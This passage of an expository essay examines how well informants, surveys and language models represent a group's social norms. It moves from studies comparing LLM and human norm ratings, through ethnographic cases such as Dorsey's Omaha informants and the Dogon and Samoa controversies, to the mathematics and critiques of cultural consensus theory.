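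Bursztyn and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. In a further national survey, many men said they rarely or very rarely discussed the question with male friends and relatives. Those who discussed it often made very small errors on average, while those who rarely discussed it made very large ones. In the hotel, men who knew more people in the room also guessed more accurately. These are only correlations, and men who know their friends agree may be more willing to raise the subject.

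Fear of disapproval cannot explain every error. In Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment, players greatly overestimated how many others thought a coin toss was a fair way to divide $10, yet people had no obvious reason to hide their views about that. The players probably had few chances to learn what others thought of such an unusual proposal.

So a man from Riyadh, like the Munich landlady, may be a reliable source on one norm and an unreliable one on another. A test on customs such as taking off shoes at the door would show that he pays attention and knows local manners, but not whether he knows what his neighbours privately think about women's work.

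### Comparing people with language models

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) can seem to show that people know their own norms less well than machines do. In the study, 555 American participants each rated 50 of 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as playing cards in church or drinking water at a job interview. The researchers treated each scenario's average rating as the norm and measured how far each person's ratings, and each model's estimates, fell from it.

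GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people came. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 98 per cent of them.

However, the researchers told the models to estimate the average American rating, but asked the people for their own ratings. Suppose half of Americans rate a scenario 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so the scoring treats each person's own view as a 2-point error about the norm, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, although nobody gave that rating.

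Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still fair. They think a person who rates something as inappropriate is mostly reporting her perception of a shared norm, and only partly stating a preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for questions that divide people. And if the ratings are perceptions of what others think, their average will contain any mistake that most people share. Strimling and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people, too, to predict the average, which would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

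The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, calls the game "rigged in favor of humans" because human answers define what is correct. That is true of the participants as a group, but only the models knew to aim for the average. The study shows that one person's rating is a poor substitute for the average of many, and that a model's estimate is usually a better substitute. It is therefore stronger evidence about representativeness than about knowledge.

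Asking several models would not remove the errors, because the models tended to be wrong in the same direction. For example, people rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and two of the other three models were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people took "reading" to mean reading hymns and prayers, while the models' estimates were based on someone absorbed in a book.

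Three of the same researchers later looked beyond the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated 150 scenarios. In the average society, the models outperformed between 46 and 82 per cent of respondents, depending on the model. GPT-5 outperformed 94 per cent in one society but only 5 per cent in another. The survey samples were not representative. On average, 70 per cent of respondents were students, but the students' averages were nearly identical to those of the full samples.

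The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates also poorly tracked which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, correlating with the survey averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. Within a single society, their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, depending on the model. A model can score well within a society by reproducing norms that most societies share, even if it misses what is particular to that one. None of the four models recovered the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

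The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about how cultures differ over behaviour they find vulgar, though they treat this as provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. If they are right, the models made larger errors on behaviours that people discuss less explicitly, much as the Saudi men in the national survey who rarely discussed the subject made the largest errors.

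### Paying people to match one another

In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a way to ask about norms using a coordination game. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They earn money if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the group's most common rating, so they do best by giving the rating they expect others to give. A participant who privately thinks it is fine to keep all the money instead of sharing it, but knows that most people call this selfish, earns more by rating it inappropriate.

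The game removes much of the ambiguity in Strimling and colleagues' ratings, because participants know they should report the shared view, not their own. It comes closest to measuring normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think people ought to do. It does not measure personal attitudes or practice.

Because participants rate every action, the game also measures how people judge actions other than the one they consider best. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) applied the method to the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. Participants considered the same division most appropriate whether a human or a language model acting on someone's behalf divided the money. But they rated the model's choices as less appropriate overall and disagreed more about selfish divisions than about generous ones.

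A coordination game pays people for giving the same rating as the others, so it can reward a mistake they share. If most men privately approved of women working but expected the rest to call it inappropriate, "inappropriate" would be the winning answer. Bursztyn and colleagues instead paid men for guessing what the others had privately said, so a man who underestimated their support for women working was less likely to win.

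## How ethnographers choose and check informants

Anthropologists have mostly learned a people's norms by questioning a few of its members for weeks or years, and their readers have seldom found out whether those members agreed. James Owen Dorsey usually printed both versions in *Omaha Sociology* (1884) when Two Crows and Joseph La Flèche contradicted what another Omaha had told him. Two Crows was a chief of the Hañga clan, and La Flèche, a Ponka by birth, had been a head chief of the Omaha, a people of about 1,100 in Nebraska. *Excursions in Siouan Sociology* (Miller 1985) recounts that Dorsey checked his material with Two Crows, who visited Washington with La Flèche in 1882. Dorsey had started learning the language in 1871 as a missionary to the Ponka, who spoke the same dialect as the Omaha, according to the biographical note in his *Siouan Sociology*.

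### What Two Crows denied

Some denials concerned whether a belief was true. At the first thunder of spring, members of the Elk clan and their ritual helpers held a sacred pipe to the sky and addressed the thunder god. A man who had helped told Dorsey that the rain always stopped when the rite ended. La Flèche and Two Crows replied, "How is it possible for them to stop the rain?" They did not deny that the clans performed the rite, or that other Omaha believed in it. With only a yes-or-no label, a reader could not tell whether "no" meant that the rite doesn't work or that the Omaha don't believe it does.

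Other disagreements involved the speakers' interests. Gahige, chief of the Black Shoulder clan, said that his clan had first owned the sacred pipes, which the chiefs smoked when they made decisions for the whole people. La Flèche and Two Crows said that the pipes belonged to Two Crows's own clan, the Hañga, which had merely appointed the Black Shoulder clan to look after them. Dorsey thought there was some truth in Gahige's story but based his account on the Hañga version.

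Dorsey had to choose between a member's account of the Deer Head clan and that of two outsiders. Lion, who kept the clan's pipe, said the whole clan assembled on the fifth day after a birth to name the child. La Flèche and Two Crows said the family invited only one old man. Lion also counted four subdivisions in the clan, while the outsiders recognised three "for marriage purposes". The counts may be compatible, since a clan can have more divisions for ceremonies than for deciding who may marry whom.

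Dorsey's own observations did not always settle what the norm was either. On the Ponka reservation in 1872 he noticed several young men on horseback waiting for a girl to leave the mission house. He learned that they meant to race after her and that whoever caught her would marry her. La Flèche and Two Crows accepted that the young men had been there, but insisted that this was no regular Ponka custom and that the girl must have been a widow of loose morals.

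R. H. Barnes (1984), in *Two Crows Denies It*, reexamined the whole record of Omaha kinship and clans. By Miller's account, he thought that Dorsey had relied too much on Two Crows, which distorted his picture of the clans and their ranks. Barnes also suggested that competing ways of classifying groups may be normal where many people propose them for different purposes and no central authority chooses among them. If so, some of the contradictions Dorsey recorded had no correct answer. Miller is less critical of Dorsey and values the recorded disagreements because they show how much each man's account depended on his place in the society.

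La Flèche, one of the two men who checked Dorsey's account of Omaha religion, had openly rejected part of that religion. The Omaha greased a sacred pole every year after the summer hunt, for fear that deep snow would otherwise hinder the next hunt. La Flèche had opposed the ceremony, and when he lost a leg, the old men told people that this was his punishment.

In *Why Cultural Anthropology Needs the Psychiatrist* (1938), the American linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir recalled reading Dorsey as a student. He was shocked to read that Two Crows denied something, because he thought an anthropologist should resolve such conflicts before publishing. He later decided that Dorsey had been ahead of his time. Dorsey had lived close enough to the Omaha to know that he was describing particular people, who could disagree even about matters beyond personal opinion.

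Sapir (1932) pointed out in *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* that many general statements about a people rest on a few individuals, or on one. Sometimes this does no harm. Any normal Haida, he thought, could have told a visitor that the Haida of British Columbia were divided into Eagles and Ravens. But only one man had ever vouched for the five stacked worlds that the anthropologist Franz Boas reported as the cosmology of the Bella Coola, another people of the region. One man's testimony can't show whether these worlds were standard Bella Coola belief, his own invention, or his elaboration of something simpler that everyone knew.

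### Key informants

A key informant is someone whom a researcher questions repeatedly and at length because that person knows more than others or explains it better. According to *The Key Informant Technique* (1957), by the Canadian anthropologist Marc-Adélard Tremblay, the ideal informant has a role in the community that exposes him to the relevant information, has absorbed that information, is willing to share it, can express it clearly, and is impartial, or at least has biases that the researcher knows about. A researcher can find out about the role in advance but has to talk to the person to judge the rest.

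A researcher who chooses informants by role alone can be misled, because a person may have the standing to perform a ritual without knowing its words. One Omaha man held the office of filling the sacred pipes for the chiefs, but he didn't know the secret words the task required because his father had died without passing them on. La Flèche's son Frank told Dorsey that none of the seven chiefs knew their own part of the ritual for unwrapping the pipes. Learning the laws of the pipes took four days and cost many horses, and a quarrelsome or stingy man could not learn them.

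Ethnographers often begin with whoever will talk to them and then meet others through introductions. Michael Agar warned in *The Professional Stranger* (1980) that the first people to approach an ethnographer are often either people who regularly deal with outsiders on the group's behalf or people the group considers deviant. Both kinds can know a great deal.

The qualities that make people good at explaining their culture can also make them atypical of it. Victor Turner's best source on the rituals of the Ndembu, in what is now Zambia, was a healer he called Muchona. *Muchona the Hornet* (1959) describes him as a slave woman's son who had lived in many villages without quite belonging to any. He knew an extraordinary range of rites and loved to discuss what they meant, and Turner thought that his life as an outsider had helped make him reflective. Most Ndembu took part in rituals without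 being able to explain them as Muchona did, so Turner could learn from him what a symbol might mean, but not how many people understood it that way.

Sapir, too, relied heavily on one unusual person. The memoir *Edward Sapir* relates that he studied the Southern Paiute language with Tony Tillohash, a student at the Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania, far from his home in the West. This was reasonable for grammar, on which native speakers largely agree, but a young man away at school would have been a riskier choice as the only source on what Paiute elders thought of the young.

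### Checking what informants say

The best-known way to check what informants say is to live among them for a long time. An ethnographer who stays for a year or more sees the same ceremony or quarrel several times and hears what people say when they are not answering questions. People also get used to her and find it harder to keep up a story that their own conduct contradicts.

Dorsey could use this check only in part. By the time he wrote, the Omaha had not gone on a buffalo hunt for about seven years, so he could not watch the hunt's ceremonies. Many American anthropologists likewise had to ask old people about a way of life that had largely disappeared. Ethnographers also have to combine observation with questions, as the example of the horsemen outside the mission house shows.

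Records sometimes provide evidence of conduct that nobody can observe any longer. The ten Omaha clans camped in a circle, five in each half, and anthropologists have often asked whether peoples organised in halves had to marry into the opposite half. According to Miller, Barnes used genealogies to show that the Omaha did not, since 41 per cent married within their own half. That is close to the 44 per cent expected if the halves made no difference to marriage. A woman who avoided only her own clan could choose from four clans in her half and five in the other, so with clans of equal size and random choices, 4/9 of marriages would be within the half.

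Ethnographers also compare informants of different rank, age and sex. Bronisław Malinowski made long residence the standard for the discipline through his work in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. When Annette Weiner worked there in the 1970s, she found that women gave away large quantities of banana-leaf bundles and skirts after a death, and that this wealth mattered greatly to the standing of their kin. Despite his long stay, Malinowski had concentrated on what men exchanged and paid this wealth little attention.

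Comparison works best when informants answer separately. Dorsey usually reports La Flèche and Two Crows as a pair, so it is hard to tell how often they reached a view independently and how often one deferred to the other. Asking the same person twice can also help. In 1878 La Flèche and others gave Dorsey one list of the Black Shoulder clan's subdivisions, and in 1882 La Flèche and Two Crows gave him a different one. Dorsey repeatedly returned to such contradictions, and sometimes concluded that the clan itself had changed as some of its branches died out.

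### Ogotemmêli and the Dogon

The French anthropologist Marcel Griaule studied the Dogon of Mali from 1931 until his death in 1956. He began with masks and other material culture. Then in 1946 a blind old hunter called Ogotemmêli offered to teach him, and Griaule published their conversations as *Dieu d'eau* (1948). Ogotemmêli told him that the god Amma had made the earth by flinging down a lump of clay, and explained how the events of creation set the pattern for weaving, farming, drumming and the layout of a house. In *Le renard pâle* (1965), Griaule and his colleague Germaine Dieterlen presented another, more intricate creation story, in which Sirius and its companion, a star too faint to see with the naked eye, were important. Art historians, architects and writers drew on these books as accounts of what the Dogon believed.

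In *Dogon Restudied*, Walter van Beek (1991) checked whether the Dogon recognised the ideas Griaule had attributed to them. He worked from April 1979 to July 1980 in a village of 1,800 people, nine kilometres from Griaule's main base at Sanga, and returned eight times over the next ten years. He also interviewed people in Sanga, including some from Griaule's circle. He found only scattered fragments of the ideas, and could not recover the two creation stories even as remnants of a largely forgotten past. Those who spoke of the special star in Griaule's account disagreed about which star it was, and said they had learned of it from Griaule.

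The passage of time doesn't easily explain this, because older descriptions of Dogon life held up well. A 1937 description of how a village installs its ritual head still fitted a different village more than forty years later. Van Beek also found that witchcraft was one of the real secrets of Dogon society, though Griaule and Dieterlen never mentioned it. He suggests that the myths grew out of Griaule's way of questioning, the colonial setting, the informants' own experience and tastes, and Dogon values, rather than out of simple fraud. Among those values, he stresses outward harmony. People who dislike open disagreement may go along with a respected visitor's interpretation.

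Griaule's defenders appeal to secrecy. Griaule said that only a minority of Dogon, perhaps 15 per cent, possessed the deeper knowledge, and Dieterlen held that the different myths belonged to different levels of initiation. Griaule's daughter Geneviève Calame-Griaule, a specialist in the Dogon language, replied to van Beek in 1991 that he had not gone through the proper steps to acquire such knowledge. She thought people might have believed the authorities had sent him to test whether they were good Muslims. Andrew Apter, in *Griaule's Legacy* (2005), drew on his work with the Yoruba of Nigeria to argue that secret knowledge need not be a fixed doctrine. Its content can change with the situation, so a researcher who looks for the same text a second time may be looking for the wrong thing.

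Van Beek had anticipated part of the appeal to secrecy. He accepted that people hide things from outsiders, but expected secret knowledge to leave traces in public ritual and ways of thinking, and argued that a secret known to very few is marginal to a culture. He also admitted that he had expected the myths to be highly constructed, though finding them, he said, would have been a greater coup than disproving Griaule. His restudy began more than thirty years after Griaule's conversations with Ogotemmêli, so it can't establish what Ogotemmêli privately thought in 1946. But the books would still not describe what the Dogon in general believe, because if the myths were secret, most Dogon never knew them.

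### Mead and Freeman on Samoa

Margaret Mead went to American Samoa in 1925, at 23, to find out whether adolescence was as troubled there as in the United States. She did most of her research on the small island of Ta'ū, where she studied 68 girls from three villages. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she reported that growing up was comparatively easy for them and that casual love affairs before marriage were common.

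Derek Freeman, who had lived in Western Samoa in the 1940s and again in the 1960s, attacked Mead's findings in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983), five years after her death. He described a strict and often violent society that prized virginity in young women. He criticised Mead for staying only briefly, speaking limited Samoan and living with an American family instead of a Samoan one. His critics answered that much of his evidence came from other islands, later decades and men of rank. A chief who says that girls must remain virgins and a girl who says that some of her friends have lovers may both be telling the truth, because a society's rules can differ from how its members behave.

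In 1987 Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who was in her eighties and had travelled with Mead in 1926, said on film that she and a friend had jokingly told Mead they spent their nights with boys. Freeman centred *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead* (1999) on this account, arguing that Mead had taken the joke for fact and based her conclusions on it.

Later scholars have largely rejected the hoaxing story. Martin Orans went through Mead's field notes for *Not Even Wrong* (1996) and found that she had gathered material on sexual behaviour from other people. He found no sign that she had relied on the two women. He also criticised Mead's main claims as too vague for any evidence to refute. In *The "Fateful Hoaxing" of Margaret Mead* (2013), Paul Shankman examined two later interviews with Fa'apua'a and concluded that she had not been Mead's informant on the sex lives of adolescent girls. He found that her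 testimony, read in full, contradicted Freeman's account.

Freeman had good reasons to question Mead's methods, but his claim that she was hoaxed relied heavily on one woman's memory of a conversation six decades earlier. Talking to many girls made Mead less likely to be fooled by a joke. She could still have been wrong about Samoa as a whole, and Shankman thinks she overstated how free young Samoans were.

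### How many informants are enough

Researchers who rely on few informants often cite *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), in which Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson examined when further interviews stop yielding new themes, a point known as saturation. They used 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria about how people talk about sex and how truthfully they report it to researchers. They analysed the interviews in batches of six and counted the codes, or labels for distinct ideas, that each batch added. The thirty Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 in the first twelve. The thirty Nigerian interviews added only five more. Guest and colleagues concluded that twelve interviews may be enough when fairly similar people answer the same questions on a narrow subject, and warned that more varied groups would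 need more.

A little arithmetic shows what saturation can establish. Suppose that a share p of a population holds an idea and would mention it if interviewed. The chance that it comes up at least once in n interviews with randomly chosen people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twelve interviews will probably reveal the common ideas in a population and miss many of the rare ones. An idea held by a quarter of the population has a 97 per cent chance of coming up, while one held by a twentieth has a 46 per cent chance. But researchers add a code for an idea the first time someone mentions it, so the list of codes is the same whether one woman in twelve holds the idea or all of them do. To estimate how common an idea is, a researcher needs to count the people who hold it in a suitable sample. Interviews can also reach saturation early because the people interviewed share a mistake, as most of the men in Riyadh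 did about support for women working.

Ethnographers can reply that they are studying a group's pattern, not sampling opinions. In *National Character* (1953), Mead argued that any member of a group is a perfect sample of the group's pattern if the researcher properly specifies the member's position in it. She held that a Harvard graduate with Chinese-American parents and a deaf person from an old Boston family could reveal American culture equally well, if the researcher took full account of who each was. On this view, each informant provides one perspective on a structure, and the ethnographer works out how the perspectives fit together.

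This is a serious defence, but it depends on knowing which positions exist and how they affect what people say. An ethnographer learns this through long contact. She sees people follow a rule, break it and joke about it, and they correct her when she gets it wrong. When she quotes one informant, the quotation may illustrate something she has seen dozens of times. Long contact gives her good grounds for saying how a custom works and what happens to those who ignore it, but much weaker grounds for saying what share of people privately approve of it, since even lifelong neighbours can misjudge that.

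Long contact with a culture does not guarantee a reliable account either. Griaule had known the Dogon for fifteen years when he met Ogotemmêli. Readers can judge an ethnographer's conclusions better when they know who the informants were and where they disagreed. Dorsey had two people check his statements, just as Dey and colleagues used two students per country. But Dorsey had spent years among the Ponka and the Omaha, and he told his readers which clan Two Crows belonged to and what Two Crows denied.

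## Inferring who knows a culture from how much people agree

When Dorsey's informants contradicted one another, he had to decide whom to believe from what he knew of each man. Cultural consensus theory replaces that judgement with a calculation. A researcher who doesn't know the answers asks several members of a group the same questions. She then uses how often they agree to work out how much each of them knows and which answers are right. Romney, Weller and Batchelder published the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), three years after Freeman's attack on Mead, and cited that dispute as a reason for wanting a more objective method. They got good results from as few as four informants on familiar subjects, and their theory is still the strongest formal argument for small panels.

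They built on work by the anthropologist James Boster among the Aguaruna of the Peruvian Amazon, who grow many varieties of manioc, a root crop. Boster led people through gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. Those who agreed most with the others were the most likely to repeat their answers when he tested them again. People who were guessing would have done neither, so he concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge. By this measure, women knew more about manioc than men.

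### What the theory assumes

In this theory, an informant's competence is the probability that she knows the group's answer to a question without guessing. Romney and colleagues assume three things about how informants answer.

1. There is one answer key. Each question has a single correct answer, which is the same for every informant because they all share a culture.
2. Informants answer independently. Their answers resemble one another only because each informant is partly right, so one person's mistakes give no clue to another's. (Pluralistic ignorance breaks this assumption, because people then make the same mistake together.)
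3. Each informant is equally competent on every question, which means that no question is harder than the rest.

The third assumption is plainly unrealistic, but in simulations the method still worked when questions differed a lot in difficulty. It worked poorly when informants believed wrong answers were correct.

### From agreement to competence

Suppose informants i and j have competences Dᵢ and Dⱼ, each question has L possible answers, and anyone who doesn't know the answer picks one at random. The two can match in three ways. Both may know the answer, with probability DᵢDⱼ. One may know it while the other guesses correctly, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L. Or neither may know it and both happen to pick the same answer, right or wrong, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L. These add up to

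P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

In other words, unless both know the answer, at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. If m is the share of questions on which the two actually matched, putting m in place of the probability and solving for the product gives

DᵢDⱼ = (Lm − 1)/(L − 1)

For true-or-false questions, the right-hand side is 2m − 1, which is the pair's agreement corrected for lucky guesses. A researcher can calculate it without the answer key.

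The corrected agreement between two informants gives only the product of their competences, so an agreement of 0.36 could come from two people with competence 0.6, or from one with 0.9 and another with 0.4. Researchers with two judges per country, like Dey and colleagues, therefore can't use the theory. Three informants make three pairs, which is enough to find each person's competence.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered forty true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Students 2 and 5 gave the same answer to 27 questions, students 2 and 9 to 25, and students 5 and 9 to 34. After the correction, these become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Multiplying the two products that include student 2, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves only her competence:

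D₂² = (0.35 × 0.25)/0.70 = 0.125, so D₂ ≈ 0.35

The same steps give about 0.99 for student 5 and 0.71 for student 9. Because these questions had known answers, the researchers could also score the students directly, which gave 0.35 for student 2 and 0.80 for both student 5 and student 9. The method was right about student 2, but it made student 5 look almost infallible and much better than student 9, though each had answered 36 questions correctly. Small chance differences in how many answers matched caused this error. Given the students' real competences, student 2 would be expected to match each of the others on about 26 questions, and students 5 and 9 to match each other on about 33. Each actual count differs from the expected one by less than two.

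More informants make the estimates steadier, because N informants form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and a computer can find the competences that best fit all of them. When the researchers added a fourth student, the estimates for students 5 and 9 moved to 0.90 and 0.76. With all 41 students, they were 0.78 and 0.74, and the whole group's competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it.

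The formula also requires that people who guess do not favour one answer. Suppose three annotators know nothing about a country, but each says yes to four statements in five because most statements sound plausible. Any two will match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the statements. That becomes 0.36 after the correction, so each annotator will seem to have a competence of 0.6. They will all seem perfectly competent if they say yes to everything, as the students evidently did for some of the countries in Dey and colleagues' study.

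The remedy is to measure agreement by covariance, which shows whether two people tend to say yes to the same statements, however often each says yes overall. This method works only if people sometimes say no, so the list needs some false statements. In the Irvine test, 21 of the 40 statements were false.

### From competence to the answers

Once a researcher has estimated the competences, she can calculate how likely each answer is to be the right one. Take five informants with competence 0.7 and a true-or-false question. Each knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise has an even chance of guessing it, so each is right with probability 0.85. Before anyone answers, true and false are equally likely. If all five say "true", Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that "true" is correct:

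0.85⁵ / (0.85⁵ + 0.15⁵) ≈ 0.9998

If four people say "true" and one says "false", the probability that "true" is correct is 0.995. If three say "true" and two say "false", it is only 0.85, the same as if the researcher had asked one person who said "true", because each "false" cancels one "true".

Informants with different competences count unequally. The weight of a true-or-false answer is

ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]

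This weight is about 1.1 for a competence of 0.5 and 2.9 for a competence of 0.9, so one person at 0.9 outweighs two people at 0.5 who disagree with her.

The rise from 0.85 for one answer to 0.9998 for five depends entirely on the informants answering independently. If all five are repeating what they learned from the same schoolbook, their answers provide no more evidence than one would.

### How few informants the theory requires

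Romney and colleagues used the model to calculate the numbers below, which are the fewest informants a researcher needs to settle at least 95 per cent of true-or-false questions at a chosen level of confidence.

| Average competence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

For example, at competence 0.7 an answer must lead by at least three votes to reach 99 per cent confidence, since a lead of two gives only 97 per cent. With nine informants, the right answer gets that lead if at least six choose it, which happens about 97 per cent of the time. With seven or eight informants, the right answer gets that lead less than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers put the chance of confidently recording a wrong answer below 1 per cent throughout their table.

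These numbers are much smaller than the samples of 300 to 1,000 that textbooks on psychological testing recommended. Romney and colleagues defend them by arguing that their assumptions are strict, they want only one answer per question, and they are studying subjects on which people largely agree. They warn that the assumptions probably fail if average competence is much below 0.5. The researcher also has to estimate competence from the same few people. If she assumes 0.7 when the truth is 0.5, she will stop at nine informants when she needed 23.

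To test a very small panel, the researchers picked four of the 41 students, two who had done well and two who had done badly. From these students' answers alone, the method got 37 of the 40 questions right. Students 5 and 9, both on the panel, had each got 36 right alone, but a researcher without the answer key would not have known whom to trust. The four students split evenly on ten questions, which a vote could not have settled, and weighting their answers gave the right answer to seven of them.

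With all 41 students, the method got every answer right except one. Most students believed an actor called Burton had played Spartacus in the film, but it was Kirk Douglas. The researchers concede they can never guard completely against such errors.

The answer key marks as false the statement that Herculaneum was the Italian city destroyed when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, presumably because its makers had Pompeii in mind. Vesuvius destroyed both cities, but the students' combined answer was also "false". The key also marks as true the legend that Nero fiddled while Rome burned. The method recovers the answers that people in a group have learned to give, whether or not those answers are correct. This is enough to identify a rule of manners, but not what people privately think.

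### Contagious diseases and hot remedies

A researcher without an answer key can still check whether the three assumptions are plausible. If each pair's corrected agreement is the product of the two informants' competences, one competence score per informant should reproduce the whole table of agreements. Factor analysis, which finds the few underlying patterns (factors) behind many correlations, should then find one dominant factor. Romney and colleagues require the first factor to be several times as large as the second and to have a positive value for every informant. An informant with a negative value tends to give the opposite of the group's answer.

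They applied this test to interviews Weller had carried out in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people. She had asked 24 women which of 27 diseases were contagious, and 23 women which diseases needed hot remedies and which needed cold. Many writers had treated the hot-cold division, which goes back to the ancient theory of bodily humours, as a belief shared across Latin America.

The answers about contagion passed easily. The first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the second for 8 per cent, every woman had a positive value on the first, and average competence was 0.82. The answers about remedies failed because the first two factors were nearly equal, at 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 women had negative values on the first. The other 12 women's answers also failed when analyzed separately. The researchers concluded that the women shared no coherent set of beliefs about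 hot and cold remedies.

This is the theory's most useful result for anyone who certifies norms, because it shows that the method does not always produce an answer. A simple majority vote would have classified nearly all the diseases as hot or cold, and later users would have seen a Guatemalan belief system that the women did not share.

But a pass can also hide disagreement. The researchers report that the model classified every disease as contagious or not with more than 99.99 per cent confidence. All 24 women agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis was not, but 14 said tonsillitis was contagious and 10 said it was not. A woman with a competence of 0.82 is right 91 per cent of the time, so a lead of four votes puts the odds in favour of the majority answer at (0.91/0.09)⁴, or more than 10,000 to 1.

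The split over tonsillitis is evidence against the model. If each woman had a 9 per cent chance of error, ten or more of the 24 would be wrong about a given disease only about once in 50,000 times. Tonsillitis must have been a harder question than the others, or one without a shared answer. Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the result for any single question, for much the same reason. A dataset stores its labels one question at a time, so a user who found "tonsillitis is contagious: 99.99 per cent" would not know that two in five women had said the opposite.

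### Aunger's test in the Ituri Forest

Scopus, a database of academic publications, counts 1,276 works that cite *Culture as Consensus*. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, Aunger (1999), a critic of the method, tested whether it gave consistent results on data from his own fieldwork. He had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about the foods they avoided. He repeated the standard analysis with changes such as leaving out the youngest informants, using only some of the questions, or coding the answers differently.

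Each time, he obtained a significantly different set of supposedly shared beliefs. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different groups. Although his other analyses indicated a shared system of beliefs, he found it fairly easy to put together a subsample that failed the test.

Competence was also unrelated to other signs of expertise. Different earlier studies had found that informants with high scores were more intelligent, had more schooling or were central in social networks. None of these patterns held in the Ituri, and the high scorers were not the people the community regarded as keepers of traditional knowledge.

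Aunger also argued that cultural beliefs can vary widely within a group and that people can agree for reasons other than shared culture. People learn beliefs about hot and cold remedies from one another, so these beliefs are cultural by almost any definition, yet studies had repeatedly found too little agreement about them to pass the test. Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as "hot" or "cold" in the humoral sense, which American culture does not teach. The Americans agreed with one another as much as people who had grown up with such a system, apparently because they all judged foods by spiciness and serving temperature.

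That case should worry anyone who recruits local annotators. If five of them agree that guests should thank their host, the reason may be that they know the country, or that people anywhere would say the same. Asking outsiders the same questions would help distinguish the two.

Romney replied in the same supplement of *Current Anthropology* with an article that presented cultural consensus as a statistical model. According to Mueller and Veinott's *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (2008), he used Weller's Guatemalan data to demonstrate that the method was effective. One clear example shows that the method can work, but not how often it does, which Aunger had tried to find out.

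The theory's defenders have better arguments against some of his results. He acknowledges that he constructed samples, recoded answers as missing and applied several coding schemes to the same data in ways that people who use the method would consider irregular. Removing young people or changing the questions may also change whose knowledge the researcher is measuring, or what that knowledge is about, so different answers need not mean the method is faulty. A researcher who tries enough subsamples can also expect to find one that fails.

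The random samples from a single ethnic group are harder to explain away. If the assumptions held and the samples were large enough, two such samples should give the same answer to nearly every question that both settle with 99 per cent confidence. Aunger's summary doesn't give the number of answers that changed, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. But if answers changed even in data that passed the one-factor test, passing doesn't guarantee the level of confidence that the formula gives. A researcher can check this in her own data by randomly splitting her informants in half and comparing the two groups' answer keys, though she will need about twice as many informants as the table recommends.

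The finding about expertise follows from the method, which measures competence by agreement with the rest of the sample. A specialist can score badly by knowing things that the others don't. Muchona, Turner's best source on Ndembu ritual, would probably have scored poorly in a sample of neighbours who could not explain their own ceremonies.

Gatewood (2012), in *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, recommends the theory to other cognitive scientists but describes an informant's score as a measure of how well she "represents the entire sample". So a high score shows knowledge only when the questions have knowable answers and most informants know many of them. Otherwise it shows that the informant is typical of the sample.

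The panel may not be typical of the population. Gatewood observes that anthropologists very rarely choose informants by probability sampling, in which each member of a population has a known chance of selection. The theory does not correct for this. For example, nine students at one university might agree perfectly on an answer key that their grandparents would not recognise.

### Groups with more than one answer key

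People's answers can fail the one-factor test because everyone has a different opinion, or because there are several camps whose members agree among themselves. Mueller and Veinott developed cultural mixture modelling to tell these cases apart. The researcher chooses a number of groups, and a computer assigns people to them at random. It then works out the most likely answers for each group, moves each person to the group whose answers best fit their own, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher does this for different numbers of groups, starting with one. More groups always fit the data more closely, so she uses a statistical penalty for complexity to choose among the results.

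They tried the new method on 19 votes in the United States Senate in 2005 and 2006 that mattered to a federation of trade unions. The senators were divided along a single dimension, and more than half of them had negative values on the first factor. That factor was 25 times as large as the second, which on its own could be mistaken for overwhelming agreement. Without using party membership, the method found four groups: 30 Democrats, 39 Republicans, another 15 Republicans, and a group of 14 Democrats, one independent and one Republican.

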